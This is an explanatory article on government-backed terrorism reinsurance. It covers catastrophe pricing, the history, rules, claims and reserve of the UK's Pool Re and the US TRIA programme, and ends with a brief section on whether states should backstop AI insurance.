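# Pool Re: the UK terrorism reinsurer's reserve, the fee it pays the Treasury, and what they offer as a model for AI

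## Why governments stand behind some kinds of insurance

Since 1993, the British company Pool Re has insured other insurers against the cost of terrorist damage to commercial property in Great Britain. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, has promised to lend it money if a very large attack empties its funds. Arrangements like this are fairly common. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2016), a comparison by the audit office of the US Congress, includes sixteen national terrorism schemes, and in ten of them a government carried some or all of the risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that joint public-private programmes for flood insurance are also spreading, and that insurance covers less than 30% of flood losses in more than half of its member and candidate countries.

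Insurance is ordinarily a private business, but governments tend to step in where insurers cannot set prices in the usual way.

### Pricing an ordinary loss and a catastrophe

The premium, or price of insurance, has to cover the claims an insurer expects to pay, the cost of running the business and, as GAO adds, the cost of capital, which is the return investors want on the money an insurer holds for a bad year. Expected claims are easy to work out for something like house fires. Kunreuther (1998), in *Insurability Conditions and the Supply of Coverage*, gives the example of a home worth $100,000 with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in any year. The expected loss is the product of the two, or $100 a year.

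One such policy is a gamble for the insurer, and so are a thousand. With a thousand policies, the insurer expects one fire a year, but in about one year in four it will have two or more, having collected enough for one. With a million, it expects 1,000 fires a year, and in nineteen years out of twenty it will have between roughly 940 and 1,060. By the law of large numbers, the more independent risks an insurer pools, the closer the average claim comes to the expected figure, and the less spare capital it needs for each policy.

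All of this depends on the fires being independent. If the million homes instead stand in one city on a fault line, and the 1 in 1,000 danger is an earthquake that flattens them all, the expected loss is still $100 a home. But the insurer now pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000, and $100 billion in the remaining one. Premiums of $100 a home bring in $100 million a year, so collecting enough would take a thousand years, and the earthquake may come in year three. Selling more policies in the same city would increase the amount the insurer owes when it does.

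The insurer could try to keep $100 billion of investors' capital ready. If investors want an extra 5% a year for risking that money, the capital costs $5 billion a year, or $5,000 a home, to cover an expected loss of $100 a home. Real insurers do much better than this because the same capital can also back policies against European storms and Florida hurricanes, which are unlikely to strike in the same year. Still, when losses are rare, huge and correlated, the cost of capital can make up most of the price, and many customers will not pay it.

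Nobody knows that the chance is 1 in 1,000, either. Kunreuther notes that earthquake specialists would like records going back 100 to 500 years but mostly do not have them. Insurers charge more when they are unsure of the risk. Kunreuther and co-workers asked underwriters, the people who decide which risks an insurer takes and on what terms, to price earthquake cover for a factory. When experts disagreed about both the probability and the size of the loss, the underwriters wanted 1.43 to 1.77 times the premium they would charge on agreed figures. These multiples come from only 54 answers, so their exact values deserve little weight, but the price went up in every version of the question.

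Terrorism is even harder to insure, because attackers can adapt. Several insurers interviewed for GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2017) said that protecting one target may lead attackers to change their tactics. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers roughly $44 billion in 2015 prices, and afterwards insurers in the United States generally stopped covering terrorism.

Gollier (2005), in *Some Aspects of the Economics of Catastrophe Risk Insurance*, defines a risk as uninsurable when there is no deal that buyer and seller would both accept. Lloyd's of London once insured against the capture of the Loch Ness monster, and insurers covered the new Ariane V rocket when it had no launch record, but nobody sells insurance against divorce. Whether a deal is possible depends on how much capital is available and how frightened its owners are, as well as on the risk itself, so insurers can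 stop covering a risk after one terrible year and resume later.

### How a loss climbs through the layers

Insurers cope with large losses by passing the upper part on to someone else. Suppose a bomb does £100 million of damage to a shopping centre. The owner pays the first £1 million, which is the policy's deductible. The insurer pays the next £9 million, which is its retention. Above £10 million, the insurer has reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. The reinsurer pays the next £30 million from its own funds and the £20 million after that from retrocession, which is cover it has bought from private companies. The state covers the remaining £40 million. A government promise to pay, or to lend, once losses exceed what insurers can bear is called a backstop.

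The table lists the layers of money from bottom to top, in the order they are used. The last column gives an example with a smaller bomb.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Share of a £100m loss | Share of a £25m loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above £60m | The state (backstop) | £40m | nothing |
| £40m to £60m | Private retrocession | £20m | nothing |
| £10m to £40m | Reinsurer | £30m | £15m |
| £1m to £10m | Insurer (its retention) | £9m | £9m |
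| First £1m | Owner (deductible) | £1m | £1m |

Most reinsurance has a limit, and the insurer must pay for losses above it. In an example of Kunreuther's, an insurer buys reinsurance for losses between $50 million and $100 million from a disaster. If the disaster costs $130 million, the insurer must cover the last $30 million itself. If it cannot find the money, it fails and its customers' policies become worthless. The great New York fire of 1835 put most of the city's fire insurers out of business.

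The industry compares the prices of layers by their rate on line, which is the yearly price of a layer divided by the most it can pay. IRMI's *Rate on line*, an insurance glossary entry, gives the example of $10 million of cover for $2 million a year, a rate of 20%, at which five years of premiums would repay one full loss. If the retrocession in the table costs £1 million a year for its £20 million of cover, the rate on line is 5% and the payback takes twenty years. If a buyer thinks losses will reach that layer once in a century, expected claims account for at most one of those five percentage points, and the rest pays for capital, expenses and uncertainty.

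### What a state can do that an insurer cannot

The main economic argument for a public top layer is that the state can spread a loss over the whole population and over later generations, which private companies cannot. After an earthquake, for example, a government can borrow $100 billion and raise taxes for thirty years to repay it. *The Government as Reinsurer of Catastrophic Risks* (Bruggeman, Faure and Fiore, 2010) sets out this argument, drawing on earlier work by Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan. For terrorism, there is also the argument that governments know more about the danger than insurers do, and partly control it, because they run the police and the intelligence services.

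Not everyone accepts that the market had failed. Insurers gain when the state takes on the worst part of a risk, so they have a reason to exaggerate how uninsurable it is. Levmore and Logue, two of the sceptics whom Bruggeman and colleagues discuss, thought that private companies would probably have supplied terrorism cover without help. This is difficult to test once a government has stepped in, because nobody sees what the market would have done alone.

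A practical reply to the sceptics is that governments pay anyway. After a disaster, few politicians can refuse relief to people who have lost their homes or businesses; Italy was spending €3.5 billion to €4 billion a year on it. This relief comes from general taxation and goes to people whether or not they took precautions. It may also discourage people from buying insurance, which economists call charity hazard, although the few empirical studies that Bruggeman and colleagues could cite had not found this effect. Even without charity hazard, promising support in advance has the advantage that the government can set conditions and charge for it.

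Governments differ in how much they promise to cover. In 2015, according to GAO, the Dutch government's layer of terrorism cover was capped at €50 million and the Danish one at 15 billion kroner, while the French one had no limit. A cap formally limits what taxpayers owe, but if an attack caused losses above it, the government would face uncompensated victims and might well end up paying through grants or loans.

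### Before or after the loss, free or for a price

When a government covers the top layer of losses in an insurance scheme, the scheme's designers must decide when to collect money and whether the government charges for its promise. The British and American terrorism schemes differ on both points. Pool Re builds up a reserve in advance and pays the Treasury every year for its backing. The American scheme, under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), collects nothing for the federal share until after an attack, and the government does not charge for its promise.

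A pre-funded scheme collects and saves premiums before any loss, so money is available when a loss comes, and the people who pay are the ones who run the risk. But the fund may be too small, especially in its early years, and saving takes discipline. France has a state-owned reinsurer for natural disasters, the Caisse Centrale de Réassurance (CCR). Claims under French disaster insurance averaged only about 60% of premiums in its first twenty years, yet, as Bruggeman and colleagues recount, CCR never built up a substantial reserve. Part of the money went back to insurers to cover administrative costs that were largely imaginary. In 1999, a year with floods and storms but no exceptionally large single disaster, the French government had to put in three billion francs, about €457 million.

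A post-funded scheme waits for the loss and then recovers the money, usually through a surcharge on everyone's policies. Nobody has to estimate the loss in advance, and no capital sits unused for decades. It is also cheap to run. US Treasury officials told GAO that collecting a charge up front would take 15 to 20 more full-time staff, while recovering losses after an attack would need three. But the surcharge comes when the economy may already be in trouble, and it falls on whoever is buying insurance by then, including firms that did not exist at the time of the attack. Before an attack, owners also pay no charge from which they could learn that their building is risky.

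Economists agree more than they usually do that governments should charge for backing insurance. GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2001), published a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, describes federal insurance as subsidized if it is priced below its long-run cost and the government pays the difference. Bruggeman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to state reinsurance and want governments to charge a price that reflects the risk.

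That price is hard to work out. If a bomb large enough to use all of the state's £40 million layer in the table comes once in 500 years, the expected cost is £80,000 a year. If it comes once in 100 years, the expected cost is £400,000 a year. No one can say which is right, and a government that knows no more than the insurers can't choose any better than they can. If the state lends the money and is repaid, the expected cost is far below either figure, but a guarantee of a loan when nobody else would lend is still worth paying for.

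GAO avoids part of the difficulty by separating two kinds of charge. A "premium-like charge" is meant to raise enough to pay the government's share of future losses, which requires estimating those losses. A "backstop charge" is a fee for the promise alone, and the government still recovers its actual losses afterwards. The backstop charge can be fairly rough because it doesn't have to cover claims. It also shows that timing and price are separate choices, since a government can charge for its promise and still recover its losses later.

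### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Moral hazard is the tendency of people with insurance to take less care, and a state that covers the top layer of losses bears the consequences. In Kunreuther's example, a customer has a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100, so the insurer charges $10. Once insured, the customer grows careless and the chance rises to 3 in 10. The insurer now expects to pay out $30 and lose $20 on each policy.

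Insurers have long encouraged customers to take care by leaving them with part of the loss, through a deductible, and by tying the price to precautions. After a mill inspection in 1865, Edward Manton, president of the fire insurer Boston Manufacturers, noted that the company should renew at the same price if the mill added another pump, and charge more if it did not. Boston Manufacturers was a mutual, owned by its customers, as Pool Re is. Tying the price to precautions is less certain to work for terrorism. One insurer told GAO that it looks at guards, fences and alarms before accepting a client, but three doubted that such measures were worth their cost against terrorists, who can pick another building. Reinsurers face the same problem with insurers. An insurer that passes on nearly all of a loss has little reason to check the building, so reinsurers require it to keep a share of the loss,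 called a retention.

Adverse selection comes earlier, when people decide whether to buy insurance. Suppose half the customers have a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100, half have a 3 in 10 chance, and the insurer can't tell them apart. It charges everyone the average expected loss, $20. Most of the safer half find this too expensive and don't buy, while the riskier half do, so the insurer loses about $10 a policy. Raising the price drives away more of the safer customers. The owner of an office tower in central London has more reason to want terrorism cover than the owner of a rural warehouse, so a scheme that sold only to those who asked would mostly insure high-risk buildings.

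Insurers can also select against a reinsurer by keeping the good risks and passing on the bad. For years they passed mainly bad risks to CCR, until in 1997 it began making insurers with mostly bad portfolios keep more of the risk. A scheme can also make cover compulsory, or require insurers to hand over all their business of a given kind. This prevents selection, but it makes those with low risks subsidize those with high risks.

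### The same question for AI

Recently, researchers and insurers have begun to ask whether governments should stand behind AI insurance too. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. They think losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would already strain private insurers, and that governments would have to provide most of the cover for much larger losses. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business and would benefit if the market grew. But the problem exists regardless of that interest, because a developer whose model caused a loss on that scale could owe far more than it owns, and so could its insurer.

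## 1992 to 2014: the founding of Pool Re and the growth of its reserve

In April 1992, the Provisional IRA set off a bomb in the City of London, the capital's financial district. The IRA was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, and by then was also trying to damage the British economy. The bomb killed three people and wrecked the Baltic Exchange, a shipping market. Leslie Lucas, then Pool Re's chief executive, said in a 1996 speech that it cost insurers around $555 million (The Royal Gazette, *Pool Re finds UK market niche*).

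British insurers had until then included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. They could do this because reinsurers carried the larger losses, but reinsurers were already in trouble. In a Commons debate (Hansard, 1993), Stuart Bell, speaking for the Labour opposition, listed recent disasters, including the Piper Alpha oil rig explosion, Hurricane Hugo and the San Francisco earthquake. He said that insured losses of about $1 billion had occurred once every few years before 1987 but now occurred every year.

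After the St Mary Axe bombing, reinsurers gave notice that their property contracts would exclude terrorism from 1 January 1993. Lucas recalled that the reinsurers saw the bombings as political and therefore the government's responsibility. Insurers did not want to carry the risk alone, and in November 1992 they announced that they would stop covering terrorism in commercial policies from the same date.

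Neil Hamilton, the minister who took the scheme through the Commons, said this was typical of reinsurers at the low point of the market's cycle, when they turn away their least attractive business. If he was right, private cover would return when the market recovered, and the government would only have to fill the gap until then.

### The bargain of December 1992

The insurers preferred the system in Northern Ireland, where the state compensates property owners directly for terrorist damage, but ministers did not want to extend it to the rest of the country. Michael Heseltine, the minister responsible for trade and industry, negotiated an alternative with the Association of British Insurers. He described it to the prime minister in a confidential minute, *Insurance Against Terrorist Attacks* (1992), now held by the Public Record Office of Northern Ireland (PRONI).

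Insurers would put their terrorism premiums into a pool, and the government would reinsure the pool. If a year's claims exceeded its premiums, the insurers would pay the excess, up to 10% of premiums. They would also pay to set up and run the pool, so Heseltine estimated that the worst possible first year would cost them about 20% of premiums. In a good year they would keep a share of the surplus. Heseltine wanted insurers to share in both losses and surpluses so that they would have a reason to control claims.

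The government's own charge would be "minimal". Heseltine thought the state would do best by letting the fund grow, because a larger fund made it less likely that taxpayers would have to pay. When the private market recovered, the pool would close and the government would take whatever was left. Officials privately gave the insurers a target of about £500 million in premiums for the first full year. Meeting it would raise commercial property premiums by 20% on average, and up to fourfold for offices in central London.

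Heseltine announced on 21 December that the government would act as reinsurer of last resort. Although there was no company, contract or law yet, the insurers agreed to keep selling terrorism cover based on the announcement and an exchange of letters with officials.

They were still relying on those letters in April 1993, when the IRA exploded a second large bomb in the City, in Bishopsgate. *Pool Re shows pounds 140m City bomb shortfall* (Durman, 1994) gives an estimate of about £700 million for the total insured cost.

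### The 1993 Act

Parliament moved quickly after Bishopsgate. The Commons debated the bill on 13 May, and the Lords took it through every stage on 27 May. Lord Boyd-Carpenter complained that peers had no time to propose amendments to a complicated measure (Hansard, 1993).

The *Reinsurance (Acts of Terrorism) Act 1993* allows ministers to pay what they owe under a reinsurance agreement covering terrorist damage to property in Great Britain, and to guarantee loans so that Pool Re can pay claims promptly. Ministers must lay the agreement before Parliament. Any money they receive goes into the Consolidated Fund, the government's general account, so the government does not set Pool Re's fees aside for future attacks.

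The Act defines terrorism as the acts of people connected with an organisation that tries to overthrow or influence a government by force. It applies only to damage to property, which later limited what Pool Re could insure. Northern Ireland kept its own system.

Hamilton warned MPs that they would not learn much from the bill, because the substance was in the contracts. The main contract was the Retrocession Agreement of 30 July 1993 between Pool Re and the trade secretary, who was later replaced as a party by HM Treasury. On the same day, Pool Re received its licence to operate and the government guaranteed its credit facility from a group of banks, according to a written answer in Hansard (1993). The arrangements applied retroactively from 1 January, so they covered the Bishopsgate bombing.

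The government's promise to Pool Re had no upper limit. Lord McIntosh confirmed this for the government six weeks after the September 11 attacks (Hansard, 2001). He was replying to a peer who had noticed that ministers could end the agreement at 120 days' notice.

### Who joins, and what they must hand over

Pool Re is a mutual that any authorised insurer of property in Great Britain may join. By April 1994 it had 217 members, including 88 syndicates at Lloyd's of London, the market where groups of underwriters insure risks together. Membership is voluntary, but an insurer that stayed out would have struggled to offer terrorism cover. The fullest account of the rules is the Office of Fair Trading's *Pool Reinsurance Company Limited* (2004), a decision by the competition regulator of the time. By then Pool Re had more than 260 members, and almost no one else reinsured commercial property in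 Great Britain against terrorism.

A member had to offer terrorism cover to any customer who held or wanted one of its general property policies, and could not sell the cover separately. Pool Re had to accept every risk its members sent, on standard terms, so two further rules prevented anyone from sending it only the worst risks.

Under the "cede all business" rule, a member had to reinsure all its terrorism business with Pool Re, so it could not keep the good risks and pass on the bad, as French insurers had done with CCR. Under the "all or nothing" rule, a customer that wanted terrorism cover for one property had to buy it for every property on which it had general cover. A retailer that wanted it for a shop on Oxford Street, for example, also had to buy it for its shop in Shrewsbury.

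The Office of Fair Trading concluded that both of these rules restricted competition, as did the ban on selling terrorism cover separately. Nearly all the potential customers of a private reinsurer that wanted to compete with Pool Re would already be under contract to send their business to Pool Re. The regulator still exempted the rules for three years, because it thought that without them the pool might not survive and the Treasury might not give unconditional backing to a company on which insurers could offload their worst risks. This is a fair defence of the rules, but they also made it harder for private reinsurers to return and take over, as the plan intended.

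The rules stopped a customer from choosing which of its buildings to insure against terrorism, but a business with a single shop in a quiet town could decline the cover altogether, and many did. Durman reported that most businesses in London and other large cities had bought it, but that take-up was lower in the provinces. Pool Re's premiums for 1993 came to £222 million, less than the £350 million a year that its founders had publicly expected and the £500 million in Heseltine's minute.

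### Pricing by zone

At first Pool Re set the rates that policyholders paid, and members passed the whole terrorism premium on to it. Hamilton gave MPs some typical annual prices for terrorism cover. Insuring a £10 million office block cost £8,000, or at most £12,000, in a city centre and £1,600 elsewhere. Insuring a £100 million city-centre block cost £50,000 to £75,000. Hamilton pointed out that the £10 million block might earn £2 million a year in rent, so its terrorism premium was less than two days' income.

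The basic policy included the first £100,000 of terrorism cover for each of buildings, contents and business interruption at no extra charge, so a small firm might not need to pay for terrorism cover at all. The member insurer paid losses up to these limits itself, which was the original retention.

In 1996 Pool Re had four rates, depending on location. By 2004 it divided Great Britain into four zones by postcode and applied one of two property rates to each, with a single national rate for business interruption. By then members were free to charge their customers what they liked.

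The tariff is crude: two towers in the same street pay the same rate even if one has far better security. The regulator accepted it because nobody had the data for a finer one. It cited Kunreuther's work on how underwriters price uncertainty, and feared that insurers left to themselves would set prices either prohibitively high or low enough to bankrupt them. Politics also limited how high the rates could go. Hamilton told MPs that the government had looked into how high premiums could rise before businesses began to move, and did not want them to reach that point.

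### What the government charged before 2015

The fee was normally 10% of the premiums Pool Re received. If the government had paid claims worth more than this, the fee equalled the claims instead. Either way, Pool Re could defer payment, with interest, until its fund reached £1 billion, and no payment could take the fund back below that level.

Suppose Pool Re collects £200 million in a year and the fee is £20 million. If a bomb empties the fund and the government has to pay £300 million, the fee for that year becomes £300 million, which Pool Re owes with interest and pays once it has rebuilt its fund. The government's reinsurance therefore worked much like a loan with no fixed repayment date, so ministers could tell both houses that they expected the scheme to cost the taxpayer nothing over its lifetime. They could not be certain, because the fund might never have reached £1 billion if large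 bombs had kept coming.

Before the government paid anything, Pool Re could also call on its members for extra premium. According to Lucas, Pool Re closed the books on each year's business after three years. If it had made a loss on that business, the members owed 10% of the loss, up to 10% of the premiums they had paid. If it had made a profit, they got 10% back. In the first year, claims were £360 million and premiums were £222 million, so the call would have been about £14 million, a tenth of the shortfall.

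Pool Re could draw a larger sum from its premiums. By 1996 it collected 40% of them only if claims reached £75 million, according to Insurance Day's *Pool Re trigger unlikely to be reached*. This may be one reason its income varied so much from year to year.

Hamilton argued that the government should charge a fee because no private reinsurer could ever compete with free reinsurance, and the temporary scheme would become permanent. The government did charge, and the scheme is still running thirty-three years later. But 10% of premiums was a low price for unlimited cover, so the scheme's long life is only weak evidence against his argument.

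The £1 billion threshold almost certainly explains why Pool Re counts its payments to the Treasury only from 2001. Lucas said in 1996 that Pool Re had not yet paid the government any premium, and that one would be due when its funds reached about $1.6 billion, then about £1 billion. The premiums and claims in the next table suggest that the fund reached that level around the end of the decade. Pool Re's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) gives a total of £1,371 million in payments "over the lifetime of the scheme", of which about £883 million was for 2018 to 2021, when charges were much higher. This leaves roughly £490 million for 1993 to 2017, or about £29 million a year over 2001 to 2017.

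### The claims

The Treasury gave MPs yearly figures for premiums and claims in Hansard (2001) and again, with two more years, in Hansard's *Pool Re*. The last column below is a running total of premiums minus claims, excluding investment income, tax, expenses and the Treasury fee.

| Year | Premiums (£m) | Claims paid (£m) | Premiums less claims since 1993 (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 222.1 | 47.6 | 174.5 |
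| 1994 | 389.3 | 93.2 | 470.6 |
| 1995 | 195.8 | 86.4 | 580.0 |
| 1996 | 287.2 | 94.3 | 772.9 |
| 1997 | 318.8 | 124.9 | 966.8 |
| 1998 | 173.2 | 95.6 | 1,044.4 |
| 1999 | 50.8 | 42.4 | 1,052.8 |
| 2000 | 56.0 | 14.3 | 1,094.5 |
| 2001 | 70.8 | 3.0 | 1,162.3 |
| 2002 (printed as 2003) | 142.9 | 3.1 | 1,302.1 |

Hansard labels the last row 2003 but has no row for 2002, and the running total matches the £1.3 billion that the Office of Fair Trading gives for Pool Re's fund at the end of 2002.

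The Bishopsgate bombing led to Pool Re's first claim, which was probably also its largest. Pool Re estimated its share of the loss at about £360 million in its first annual report. Two years later, Lucas gave a figure of about $445 million, or some £280 million. Other insurers bore nearly half of the total loss. Some still had reinsurance from before the St Mary Axe bombing, and some had no reinsurance.

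Pool Re survived its first year because claims on damaged buildings take years to settle. It owed far more than it had collected, but it paid out only £47.6 million in 1993 and could meet the rest from later premiums. If another bombing as costly as Bishopsgate had followed within months, Pool Re would have been much more likely to need government money.

The IRA bombed London's Docklands in February 1996 and the centre of Manchester that June. The Docklands bomb caused about £120 million of damage, a significant part of it uninsured, according to Insurance Post's *Post history*. The estimated cost to insurers of the Manchester bomb had passed £400 million by July, according to Insurance Post's *Throwback Thursday*. Many of the businesses destroyed in Manchester had no terrorism cover. Lucas thought most of them had never expected to need it outside London. Subtracting Bishopsgate from the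 total in the table leaves roughly £245 million to £325 million for these two bombs and every smaller attack up to 2002.

Pool Re has paid £634 million for 13 certified events since 1993, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–2026* (2026). About 95% of that is already in the table, so the last two decades account for only about £30 million. That period includes the London bombings of 7 July 2005, which the Treasury certified as terrorism, as Insurance Times reported, and three certified attacks in 2017. Pool Re's website gives an inflation-adjusted total of £1.25 billion for 17 events.

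Claims dwindled even though terrorism in Britain continued. Terrorists killed 36 people and injured more than 300 in 2017, in what Pool Re's *Annual Report 2017* (2018) calls an unprecedented level of incidents. But the attacks targeted people rather than the buildings that Pool Re insures. After the attack at London Bridge and Borough Market, businesses lost trade even where their premises were undamaged, and the 1993 Act did not allow Pool Re to cover such losses.

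### Wider cover after September 2001

In the late 1990s the founders' plan looked as if it might work. The bombing had subsided, some private reinsurers had begun to cover terrorism again, and more insurers were offering terrorism cover outside the pool. Pool Re's premiums fell from £319 million in 1997 to £51 million in 1999.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 reversed this. Reinsurers withdrew again, and most of the insurers that had been selling terrorism cover on their own joined Pool Re. After the attacks, insurers also began excluding terrorism of every kind from their ordinary policies, including nuclear and biological contamination. Pool Re had been founded to deal with IRA bombs and paid only for fire and explosion, so a building owner could be left with no cover for a contaminated office.

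In July 2002 the Treasury announced that Pool Re would move to an "all risks" basis. Hansard's *Pool Re Scheme* gives contamination, aircraft impact and flood damage as examples of what this would cover. The exclusion for nuclear risks would end by January 2003. War remained excluded. Damage caused by hacking or computer viruses was also excluded until Pool Re began to cover cyber terrorism in 2018.

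Premium rates doubled when the cover was widened, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Pool Re Adds Cover, Changes Retentions* (2002). Pool Re's income then rose from £70.8 million to £142.9 million, although part of the rise must have come from insurers that had just joined. By 2016 its income was £300 million.

From January 2003 Pool Re also changed how much of their losses its members had to pay themselves. Members had previously paid the first £100,000 on each section of each policy. Each member now had one limit for any single event and another for the whole year, set in proportion to its share of the pool. These limits, called retentions, capped an insurer's losses in an attack that damaged many buildings at once, when the old rule would have cost it most. Pool Re planned to raise the retentions gradually so that private insurers would take back more of the risk.

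### Why the reserve grew

| Date | Reserve |
|---|---|
| July 2002 | £1.2bn |
| December 2002 | £1.3bn |
| December 2016 | £6.25bn |
| December 2017 | £6.49bn |
| December 2019 | £6.72bn |
| December 2020 | £6.64bn |
| December 2021 | £6.89bn |
| March 2026 | £7.4bn |

The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from Pool Re's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), and the others come from the sources above. The reserve grew by an average of about £350 million a year between the end of 2002 and the end of 2016. If it grew evenly, it would have been around £5.5 billion at the end of 2014.

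Pricing contributed a good deal to the first £1 billion of Pool Re's reserve. During a bombing campaign, Pool Re collected £1,693 million and paid out £599 million by the end of 2000. Its premiums would have covered the full cost of the Bishopsgate, Docklands and Manchester bombings, roughly £1.2 billion, though it was lucky that much of the damage fell on other insurers or on owners without cover. The government deserves some of the credit, since it insisted on sharp rate increases after Bishopsgate.

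The next £5 billion is harder to attribute to anyone. Pool Re collected premiums every year and paid almost no claims, and its investments grew. In 2019 the investments earned £272 million, nearly as much as that year's premiums.

Bishopsgate cost insurers about £700 million, perhaps £1.4 billion in today's money. At £350 million a year, Pool Re could have paid for an attack of that size every four years without its reserve shrinking, though the reserve would not have grown. It could still have grown if such attacks were less frequent, but its growth did depend on there being no attack like September 11, which cost insurers many times what Pool Re held in 2002 and several times what it holds now.

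The same figures, premiums of £300 million a year against £30 million of claims in two decades, could also mean that Pool Re charged too much. Whether it did depends mostly on the likelihood of attacks that have not happened, since most of the premium is for those. A £10 billion attack expected once in 50 years would alone justify £200 million a year, while one expected once in 500 years would justify £20 million. Twenty years without such an attack is what one would expect at the lower rate, but it would not be very surprising at the higher one.

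The reserve grew partly because of the rules on who could take money out. Unlike the French insurers whose payments helped to keep CCR's reserve small, Pool Re's members could take only 10% of the profit on a year's business. Heseltine had meant the government to have the rest when the pool closed, but by 2004 the members had the right to share the surplus if Pool Re was wound up. The Office of Fair Trading asked whether this would tempt them to stay in the pool longer, and they said the surplus was not a main factor in their decision.

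The government also took little out. A 10% fee on premiums of £300 million is £30 million. Under the terms it agreed in 2015, the Treasury has taken 50% of premiums. At that rate the fee would be £150 million, and the reserve would have grown about a third more slowly. HM Treasury's *Retrocession Agreement* (2015) kept the old terms for business from before 2015, so the change took some time to affect payments. Pool Re paid the Treasury £33 million in March 2017 and £203 million in March 2018.

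## 2002 onward: the free American backstop

In 2002 the United States Congress faced much the same problem that British ministers had faced ten years earlier. The September 11 attacks had led to insurance claims of about $59 billion in 2024 prices. Reinsurers had paid about two-thirds of that and were withdrawing from terrorism cover, so insurers began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Construction projects stalled because lenders would not finance buildings without terrorism insurance (Insurance Journal, 2026).

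Late that year Congress passed TRIA, which committed the federal government to paying most of an insurer's terrorism losses above a certain level, without charging insurers for the cover or building up a fund to pay for it.

### A programme meant to last three years

Congress expected to need TRIA only until the end of 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) describes a programme meant to calm the market while insurers gathered data and built the capacity to cover terrorism themselves.

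That purpose largely explains why there was no fund. Since 2003, American insurers have collected an average of about $3.4 billion a year in terrorism premiums. If the government had taken all of that for three years, it would have had about $10 billion, or a sixth of the September 11 claims. An upfront charge would also have made cover more expensive just when Congress wanted builders to be able to afford it. Congress chose to recover money from policyholders after an attack, whereas Pool Re's founders relied on a large fund to protect taxpayers.

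Pool Re's members choose to join, but in return for the free cover, every American insurer that sells the kinds of policy TRIA covers must offer its customers terrorism insurance, on terms close to those in the rest of the policy. The insurer can set its own price, as far as state law allows, and the customer can refuse. TRIA also covers more kinds of insurance than Pool Re. It includes commercial property, liability and workers' compensation, which pays employees hurt at work, but not home, life or health insurance. Insurers probably need the backstop most for workers' compensation, because states do not let them exclude terrorism from it or limit what a policy pays.

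### From the attack to the federal payment

After an attack, insurers would pay their customers' claims and then apply to the US Treasury for part of the money. They could apply only if the Treasury secretary, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security, had certified the attack as terrorism. The secretary would have to find that the act was violent or dangerous, that it did damage in the United States, and that the people behind it meant to coerce the public or influence the government. No secretary has ever certified an attack, so the Treasury has never paid insurers under this process.

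The table lists the rules in the order they apply. It draws on the Congressional Research Service and on the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) by the Federal Insurance Office, the part of the US Treasury that helps run TRIA.

| Step | Rule in 2026 | Earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | The attack caused at least $5m of insurance losses | Foreign attacks only, until the 2007 renewal |
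| Programme trigger | The industry's insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200m in a calendar year | None at first; $50m in 2006; $100m from 2007; rising to $200m between 2016 and 2020 |
| Insurer's deductible | 20% of the insurer's premiums in the covered lines in the previous year | |
| Federal share | 80% of the insurer's losses above its deductible | 85% before the 2015 renewal |
| Annual cap | $100bn, counting what insurers and the government pay together | |
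| Mandatory recovery | 140% of: the industry-wide retention (or total insured losses, if lower) minus the losses that insurers bore themselves | |

For example, an insurer that earned $1 billion in premiums last year from the covered lines has a deductible of 20% of that, or $200 million. Suppose a certified attack costs it $700 million, which by itself takes the industry past the trigger. The insurer pays the first $200 million. The government pays 80% of the remaining $500 million, or $400 million, and the insurer pays the other $100 million. The insurer's share is therefore $300 million, and it may have private reinsurance for part of that.

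The deductible depends on all of an insurer's covered business, however little of it is exposed to terrorism. If the same insurer had earned $4 billion, its deductible would be $800 million and it would get nothing for a $700 million loss. The trigger can also prevent a small insurer from being paid. An insurer that earned $50 million has a deductible of only $10 million, but if it loses $40 million in an attack that costs the whole industry $150 million, the government pays nothing because the industry's loss is below the trigger.

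Each year the US Treasury asks all but the small insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. For an attack on Newark, New Jersey, they estimated total losses of about $1.5 billion, of which the government would pay about $280 million. Nearly all of the government's share would go to captives, which are insurers that companies set up to insure themselves. A captive can insure a very valuable property while collecting little in premiums, and those low premiums give it a low deductible. The government would pay about two-thirds of the captives' losses in Newark and nothing to the larger domestic insurers.

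The 2026 exercise used a hypothetical physical and digital attack on a group of data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. Insurers estimated their losses at $14.6 billion, mostly under cyber policies, and the federal payment at $4.8 billion.

The government would then have to recover money under the last rule in the table. The industry-wide retention is the three-year average of all insurers' combined deductibles, and the Treasury has set it at $58.7 billion for 2026. The Ashburn losses are far below this, so the government would have to recover 140% of what it paid, or about $6.8 billion. The Treasury would collect it through a surcharge on commercial policies, including those without terrorism cover.

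After a much larger attack, the Treasury would have to recover less. If insured losses were $80 billion and the government paid $30 billion of them, insurers would bear the other $50 billion. That is $8.7 billion less than the retention, so the Treasury would have to recover only 140% of $8.7 billion, or $12.2 billion. It could choose to recover the rest, but with a surcharge of no more than 3%.

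Above the $100 billion cap, neither the government nor any insurer that has met its deductible pays anything, so the victims bear the remaining losses. An attack with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons could cost far more than the cap; one model's worst case is $625 billion. Insurers may also exclude such attacks from most policies where state law permits, so a large part of the damage might fall outside TRIA.

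### What the promise costs

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, projected that the 2005 renewal would cost $1.5 billion over ten years (Insurance Journal, 2006), and warned that nobody could reliably predict the damage in any one year. By 2020 it expected the programme to save the government money. *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget* (Beider and Torregrosa, 2020) explains that this is mainly because, after almost any attack, the government would recover more than it had paid out. Congress had also tightened the programme's terms between the two estimates.

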